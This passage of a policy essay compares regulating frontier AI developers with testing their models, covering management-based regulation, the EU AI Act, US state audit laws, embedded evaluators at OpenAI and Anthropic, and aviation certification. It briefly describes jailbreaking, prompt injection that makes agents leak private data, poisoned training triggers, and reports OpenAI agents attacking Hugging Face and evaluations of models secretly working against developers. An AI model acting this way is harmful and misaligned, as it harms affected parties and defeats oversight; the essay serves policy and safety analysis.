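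With a spending trigger, the rules apply regardless of the company's test results. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might also be reasonable to regulate any developer whose system clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft the clause cautiously.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. According to Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and they can build a new system by combining or fine-tuning old ones. A law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define which of these changes qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest reports at regular intervals instead. A covered developer would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or running, and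 the tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add substantially to capability or risk, whatever the company called the change.

### Risks outside any one model

Even a perfect examination of a model would miss some dangers. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire, without adequate checks, someone who then sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also quietly abolish the internal controls meant to prevent such things.

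Other risks depend on how a company combines its models with everything else it has. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One can carry out complicated plans on its own. The other is much weaker, but only it has secret data about biological weapons. Each might pass a test alone, but the two together could be dangerous. They also imagine a company that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The risk there would depend partly on the staff, the strategy and the other software. A developer may also use one model to train its successors or monitor its security, so a fault in that model could spread through the company.

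These cases are hypothetical. An inspector could test two models together, and design-based assessment of a whole AI system ought to include such combinations. But the inspector would first have to know that the company has both models and lets them interact, which requires examining the company. Testing would not help with the stolen training method, because the developer's own models would behave exactly as they did before the theft.

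### Banks and drugs

American law regulates many financial companies as institutions, with obligations that vary with features such as size, while its rules for medicines start from the individual drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how the risks change over time. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. After a drug leaves the factory, the manufacturer's actions do not usually make it more dangerous. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, so regulators can build a stable approval process around it.

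Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. Hundreds of millions of people may depend on one system while its developer keeps changing it and outsiders keep attacking it. Users try to talk a model out of its safeguards (*jailbreaking*). Web pages can contain instructions that trick an AI agent into revealing private information. Someone may also have planted training data that makes the model malfunction when it later encounters a particular signal. Such attacks could do widespread damage even if the model has no special ability to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to keep watching for them, and a certificate issued at release is little evidence of how well it is doing so a year later.

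The comparison with banking is a good argument for ongoing supervision, but it gives less guidance on what the supervisor should measure. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with its likely losses because both are measured in money, but nobody has an equivalent figure for an AI developer. Banking law also doesn't rely only on examining the institution. As Ball and Ramakrishnan note, consumer protection laws regulate certain financial products.

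### Making the company analyse its own risks

Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly don't specify what the rules should require, though they think some meaningful transparency requirement is justified. Their examples range from disclosure to the continuous inspections and security clearances used at nuclear plants. Between these extremes, a law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

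A theory from outside AI also helps a regulator choose. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules tell the firm what equipment or methods to use. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. They require the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, and often to keep records and submit to audits.

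The best choice depends on what the regulator can find out. If it can measure results easily, it can set a performance standard. If firms use similar, stable methods, it can prescribe the technology. Management-based rules suit industries where results are hard to measure and methods vary between firms or change quickly. Firms in these industries know much more than the regulator about how to reduce the harm, and the rules are meant to make them use that knowledge.

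Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's main cases. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control those hazards, and set a limit at each one. Plants must monitor these limits, correct any breach and keep records. They do not need advance approval for their plans, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples.

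In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI. They think fixed rules suit AI poorly because it has so many uses and changes so fast. For instance, a ban on using race as an input does not stop a model from discriminating by zip code. They would have developers document a system's uses and goals, identify ways it could fail, and do so again as the system changes. The law could also require adversarial testing and give regulators or outside auditors access to the records.

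Coglianese and Crum give the example of an experimental self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have recommended more testing at night. That is speculation, but it illustrates how examining a developer can lead to better tests of its product. They would also keep some fixed rules where the problem is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

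Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well. Its harms are hard to measure, and although there are few developers, their methods change quickly. The value of a developer's superior knowledge is less certain. A meat plant can set a cooking temperature because biologists know what heat does to bacteria. An AI developer knows much more about its model than any official does, but it may not know what would make the model safe. If it doesn't, it has no comparable limit to put in its plan.

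Coglianese and Lazer also show why a firm may prefer not to study its hazards. If a study has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million, its expected value is $100,000, and the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. But suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected value then falls by $200,000, to minus $100,000, and the firm would refuse the study even if it were free. A regulator that only makes firms carry out their plans may therefore get fewer plans, and firms may hide expensive conclusions. The regulator has to require the study as well, and see enough of the data to judge the result.

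Changing what brings a company under the rules does not remove its incentive to avoid looking for problems, because a company already covered still gains by not discovering a problem that would delay a profitable release. The regular reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would help, because they would list the company's tests as well as its findings, and a regulator could ask about a missing test.

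Requiring only a plan is sometimes enough. Massachusetts makes large users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less, but does not make them carry out the plans, on the theory that many reductions save money. Some AI safety measures are also in the developer's financial interest, since customers don't want a chatbot that leaks their data. But postponing a release usually costs the developer money, so a law that let developers choose whether to follow their plans would be weakest where safety and profit conflict most.

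### Systems beyond the regulator's reach

A company that spends less than $1 billion a year may still build something dangerous. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If that applies to the cost of building a system, a company with $100 million could soon build what had cost a regulated developer $1 billion. One of Ball's reasons for starting with the leading developers is that supervising them would at least show the government what many others will soon have.

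Ball and Ramakrishnan find this problem more worrying than accounting tricks. They argue that the most advanced systems would still pose risks of their own, so regulating the leading companies would remain necessary even when it was no longer sufficient. They admit they have no very good answer for the systems behind the frontier. A separate set of rules for companies could work if only a manageable number of firms made the dangerous systems in this group, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against malicious uses of AI.

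Examining a developer is also harder when it is foreign. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence against the assumption that more compute makes a more powerful model. Measuring spending instead of compute would not help an American regulator much in this case, because it cannot readily audit a Chinese company's accounts or interview its staff. The regulator could still test any of the company's models it obtained.

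A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Ball acknowledges that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little compute, and that the developer usually cannot monitor how people use the model. He thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but said this could change. Entity-based rules can cover the decision to publish and the tests before it, but once the weights are out, supervising the company does little about the copies that other people run. Under the reasoning Ball and Ramakrishnan apply to banks and drugs, a published model is closer to a drug that has already shipped than to a bank, which is a reason to examine the model itself before release.

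### Paperwork and influence

A company can produce the documents that management-based rules require without changing how it works. Coglianese and Crum cite studies linking such rules to lower toxic pollution and fewer food-borne illnesses, but they warn that firms may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. Auditors also need to understand what they read. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its jurisdiction, yet the US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate plans for controlling microbes. As well as relying on the plans, the department set limits for E. coli and salmonella and had meat samples tested.

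A rule that requires a plan to contain "appropriate" procedures is hard to enforce, and Coglianese and Lazer expect some inspectors to interpret the ambiguity in the firm's favour. More detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they remove the flexibility that justified relying on the firm's knowledge.

Toner and Fist warn of *regulatory capture*, in which powerful companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold reduces the pressure towards market concentration, because only the largest developers bear the cost of compliance. This addresses the cost of compliance better than it addresses those developers' influence over regulators. Toner and Fist enlisted staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors to their workshops, which suggests that much of the expertise is inside the industry. An agency that supervises only five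 to ten companies, and gets most of its information from them, may come to share their view of which risks matter. Testing their models itself would give it at least some evidence that did not come from the companies.

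## The case for examining both, and what current laws and auditors check

An inspector who both tests the model and audits the company has two chances to find a fault. Suppose the tests would miss a fault 20% of the time and the audit would miss it 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, both checks would miss it only 6% of the time. Independence is a generous assumption, because the developer supplies both the model for the tests and the records for the audit. A developer that wants to hide the fault may defeat both checks, and one that misunderstands its own model may unintentionally mislead the inspector in both.

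A better reason for examining both the system and its developer is that each examination can reveal things the other misses. Suppose testers find that an AI system refuses to help with cyberattacks because a filter blocks the requests. They would know that the filter works, but not whether an engineer could switch it off unnoticed or whether the company's own staff use a copy of the system without it. A review of the company's procedures could settle both points, but it would give little evidence that the filter works.

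The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has published a detailed proposal for examining both the system and its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to check frontier developers' safety claims using confidential information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each kind of risk, the auditor would first verify the company's claims, then compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

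Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", meaning testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they argue that much of the risk lies outside any single model, and that even a model used only inside the company can do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan are both among the paper's many contributors, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

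### Levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on the company's word. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusions.

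The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so even in a good audit, the auditors have to take some of the developer's evidence on trust.

Auditors need more access at higher levels, which may include the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

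Auditors have already had trouble with AI summaries. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, and spent a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would not have solved that problem without more time or people.

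An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. They would examine slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture periodically, review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. These checks can catch changes that a certificate issued at release would miss, but only if the auditor keeps access after the first report.

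A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) shows what access outside assessors could get at the time. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. Most of this was evidence about the system, but the questionnaire answers were the developer's own account. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post before publication.

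Several contributors to the AVERI proposal work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess frontier models and would gain work from more auditing. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the proposal would limit auditors as well as developers. It includes disclosure of financial ties, standard terms to prevent companies from choosing an auditor for leniency, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. It also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

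### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act already contains a version of the combined approach. It classes systems as *high-risk* mainly by their use, so software that ranks job applicants is on its list whether a large company or a start-up built it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must complete a *conformity assessment*.

Annex VII of the Act sets out an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The notified body examines the provider's quality-management system, which covers its written procedures for design, testing, data, risk and incidents. It also examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It can see the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may ask for the trained model and its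 weights only when all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the quality-management system.

Annex VI covers the same two subjects, but the provider checks both itself. Most of the uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, credit scoring and education, follow Annex VI. Biometric systems such as facial recognition are the main exception, and even their providers may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the official technical standards. The Act therefore always requires evidence about both the system and its provider, but for most listed uses no outsider has to examine either before the system goes on sale.

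The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with *systemic risk*, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain security. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, developers should write a framework for how the company manages risk and a report on each model. They should also generally use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

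### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, so coverage depends on both the model and the company. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the public mostly has to rely on what the developer writes about itself.

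New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. All three states require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

Illinois went further by requiring an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the change as a move from disclosure to verification. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must be audited every year, according to Freeman Mathis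 & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*.

The developer's own framework is the main standard for these audits. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model for hacking ability every six months. An auditor can confirm that the tests took place on time, but the company complies even if the promise is weak. Hibbard's draft rule of 2003 had a similar weakness. Illinois limits the problem by requiring the framework to address specific subjects. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists catastrophic-risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. A developer cannot leave out any of these subjects, but it still largely decides how strict to be.

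Illinois also collects evidence between audits. A large developer must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns and requires confidential channels for their reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So no American state will require an outside audit of a frontier developer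 before 2028.

California began regulating AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. The law distinguishes this expertise from a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An organisation can earn the designation for its skill in examining systems even if it doesn't offer compliance audits.

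SB 813 is voluntary for developers, but it gives them a modest reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Auditors who break the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier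 version also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final digest mentions only a restriction during the audit, which is weaker than the waiting period Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. That is a prediction, but it makes practical sense to set standards for auditors before requiring audits. Otherwise, companies would decide who counts as an auditor.

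General law can also apply to a developer's conduct. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack, which he blamed on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He sued under the state's unfair-competition law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations. Such a case may eventually force a close examination of the company, but only after the harm has occurred.

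### Voluntary federal commitments

The federal government has relied on cooperation. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

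On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the Accord encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Accord is voluntary, so a signatory that chose a narrow assessment would face criticism but no legal penalty.

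| Law or commitment | Trigger | Object examined | Who examines | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use | Quality management and technical documentation | Provider (Annex VI) or notified body (Annex VII) | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed above 10^25 operations | Model's behaviour, risk management, security | Developer; usually external evaluators too under the voluntary code | August 2025 |
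| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents | Developer, which reports to the public and the state | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Auditor's application | Auditor's expertise and independence; AI systems and models | State agency designates auditors; developers may hire them | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
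| California AB 1405 | Sale or conduct of a covered audit | Auditor's independence and conduct | State agency | Compulsory registration from January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training a frontier model; heaviest duties for large developers | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents | Developer, which reports to the public and the state | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training a frontier model; revenue above $500 million for audits | Compliance with the safety framework | Independent auditor, every year | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
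| White House Accord | Company's signature | Safety controls | External auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

The American laws focus on the developer's plans and conduct, and do not require a frontier model to pass a general test before release. The government still gets some evidence about the models themselves, because companies have to publish information about each new one. Europe's rules for general-purpose models come closest to requiring evidence about both the system and its developer, although the developer produces much of it.

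### Evaluators inside the companies

Before autumn 2026, outside assessors mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as tests of this kind. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff, and so can examine both the model and the decisions behind it.

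In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee-like access". An employee can follow up a rumour or read an old discussion, while a visiting tester usually sees only what someone thought to provide.

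Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic later gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

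METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's models, incidents and practices. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but gave up the right to block publication. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological safety, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle group of evaluators receives more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

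Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. A bank inspector works for the state and can use its legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR can publish a damaging report, but it cannot order Anthropic to change anything.

### OpenAI's four agreements

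On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models might secretly work against their developers. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

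METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. It can study saved versions of the model and records from OpenAI's monitoring, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI uses on its models, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internal activity, will monitor training runs and help to correct faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them.

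Thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An Illinois audit would address this gap more directly, but the agreements still produce some evidence about the developer. Transluce's work can help show whether OpenAI's staff can design a good test, and Apollo's can help show whether they understood what their training rewarded.

The assessors have less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and has to involve the company before a substantive conversation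 with anyone else. In October METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assignment was narrower than this proposal.

OpenAI answered that the industry has no agreed standard for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI presents the November agreements as the first phase of a longer programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

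The terms on publication matter as much as the terms on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its report. Apollo can publish something an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although some of the risks Brundage and colleagues want audited arise inside the company.

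Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation controls so much of the scope and can give each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, a conflict of interest that the article discloses. The criticism fairly describes who holds power, but the four groups can still find faults that OpenAI missed. A regulator could treat any fault they report as strong evidence without inferring anything from their silence on subjects outside their assignment.

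### Who pays the examiner

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. By that standard Accenture is a poor choice, however competent Faculty's staff are, because a harsh report could endanger its other income. Anthropic acknowledged that funding standards were unsettled and said it was discussing trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

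Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like an ordinary contract, which may help OpenAI without giving outsiders independent assurance.

SB 813 would let a designated auditor accept the market rate from the company it examines, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A non-profit with its own donors avoids this pressure, but there may not be enough donors to fund audits of every frontier developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in the article that Formosa Deportiva reprinted that evaluators need a viable business model.

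### The dismissals at OpenAI

An examination of a company depends on what its employees feel free to tell the examiner. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says talking to METR was his job and believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang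 warned that employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation and said their misconduct went further.

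The public evidence does not establish which account is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged breach in detail, which makes the accusation hard for the researchers to disprove. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. But if employees do not know which conversations are safe, they will probably say less to every evaluator, and an evaluator who hears no concerns will have trouble telling whether there are no problems or employees are afraid to speak.

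After OpenAI announced the November agreements, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really had employee-level access, and accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI's system of approved contacts at least makes clear to staff which conversations are permitted, but it also gives the company a say in which employees the assessors hear from.

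Existing whistleblower law only partly addresses this problem. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

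## How aviation, nuclear and medical regulators divide the work

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine examine how a company designs, builds and checks its products, as well as the products themselves. For some products, this is most of the evidence they have. People who favour testing AI systems often draw an analogy with a bridge inspector, who looks for cracks in the steel and doesn't ask whether the builder was a decent person. They are right that inspectors seldom judge anyone's character, but the analogy leaves out regulators' review of how companies work.

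### Approving aeroplanes and the companies that make them

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives separate approvals for a design, a factory and each finished aircraft. A *type certificate* covers the design. The manufacturer must show by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets detailed standards, on subjects from wing strength to the feel of the controls near a stall. A *production certificate* covers the manufacturer's ability to build copies of the approved design, and depends on the manufacturer's quality system. An *airworthiness certificate* confirms that a particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

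The production certificate is a developer-based assessment, and a good design is little use without it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off. The approved design held the panel in place with four bolts, but the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without them. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that those processes were not effective.

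The European Union also approves the organisation that designs the aircraft. A company that wants a type certificate for an airliner must hold a *design organisation approval* from the EU Aviation Safety Agency. It must show that it has competent staff and sound procedures, that a second engineer checks each demonstration of compliance, and that someone monitors whether people follow the procedures. In return, it may approve minor design changes itself. The agency then decides how closely to examine each part of a new design, based on how novel, complex and critical the part is. It also considers the company's past performance, so a good record reduces the inspection of the product but doesn't replace it.

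The United States relies on a different kind of trust, *delegated certification*. Federal law lets the FAA authorise private people to examine and test aircraft on its behalf. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a whole company, and some of the company's employees make official findings for the FAA while the company still pays them. The FAA keeps some decisions for its own staff and is supposed to supervise the rest. Most aviation authorities delegate work in some form because it gives them access to more experts than they could employ, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

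An employee's finding under this scheme is about the product, such as whether the rudder meets the rule on rudders. But a traveller who relies on that finding also relies on the employee's independence from the company.

### Software that inspectors judge by how people wrote it

Aviation regulators depend most on process evidence when they assess software. The FAA accepts DO-178C as a way of showing that an aircraft's software is acceptable. The American non-profit RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published this standard in 2011. The manufacturer first works out the worst result of a software failure, which determines the software's level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62, level D 26 and level E none. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

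Most of the objectives concern how people work. The developers write plans and coding standards, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They control every change and keep records that an auditor can follow.

The standard does require tests of the product. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software should move the tail only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all the conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2^n. With ten conditions, that is a minimum of 11 tests instead of 1,024.

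Aviation regulators use process evidence partly because they want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for any practical amount of testing to confirm. The aviation standard is based on the assumption that careful, independent checking will leave few serious mistakes, not on a measured failure rate.

Tests under DO-178C mainly check that the code does what its requirements specify. They give much less protection against a bad requirement.

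### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, Airbus was selling a new fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing decided it had no time to design a new aeroplane, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what followed. The 737 is low to the ground, so engineers mounted the new engines further forward and higher up. The aeroplane then tended to pitch up further when pilots added thrust with the nose already high. In one test manoeuvre, the control column slackened, although the rules required smooth resistance.

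Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aeroplane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty sensor gave readings that were too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

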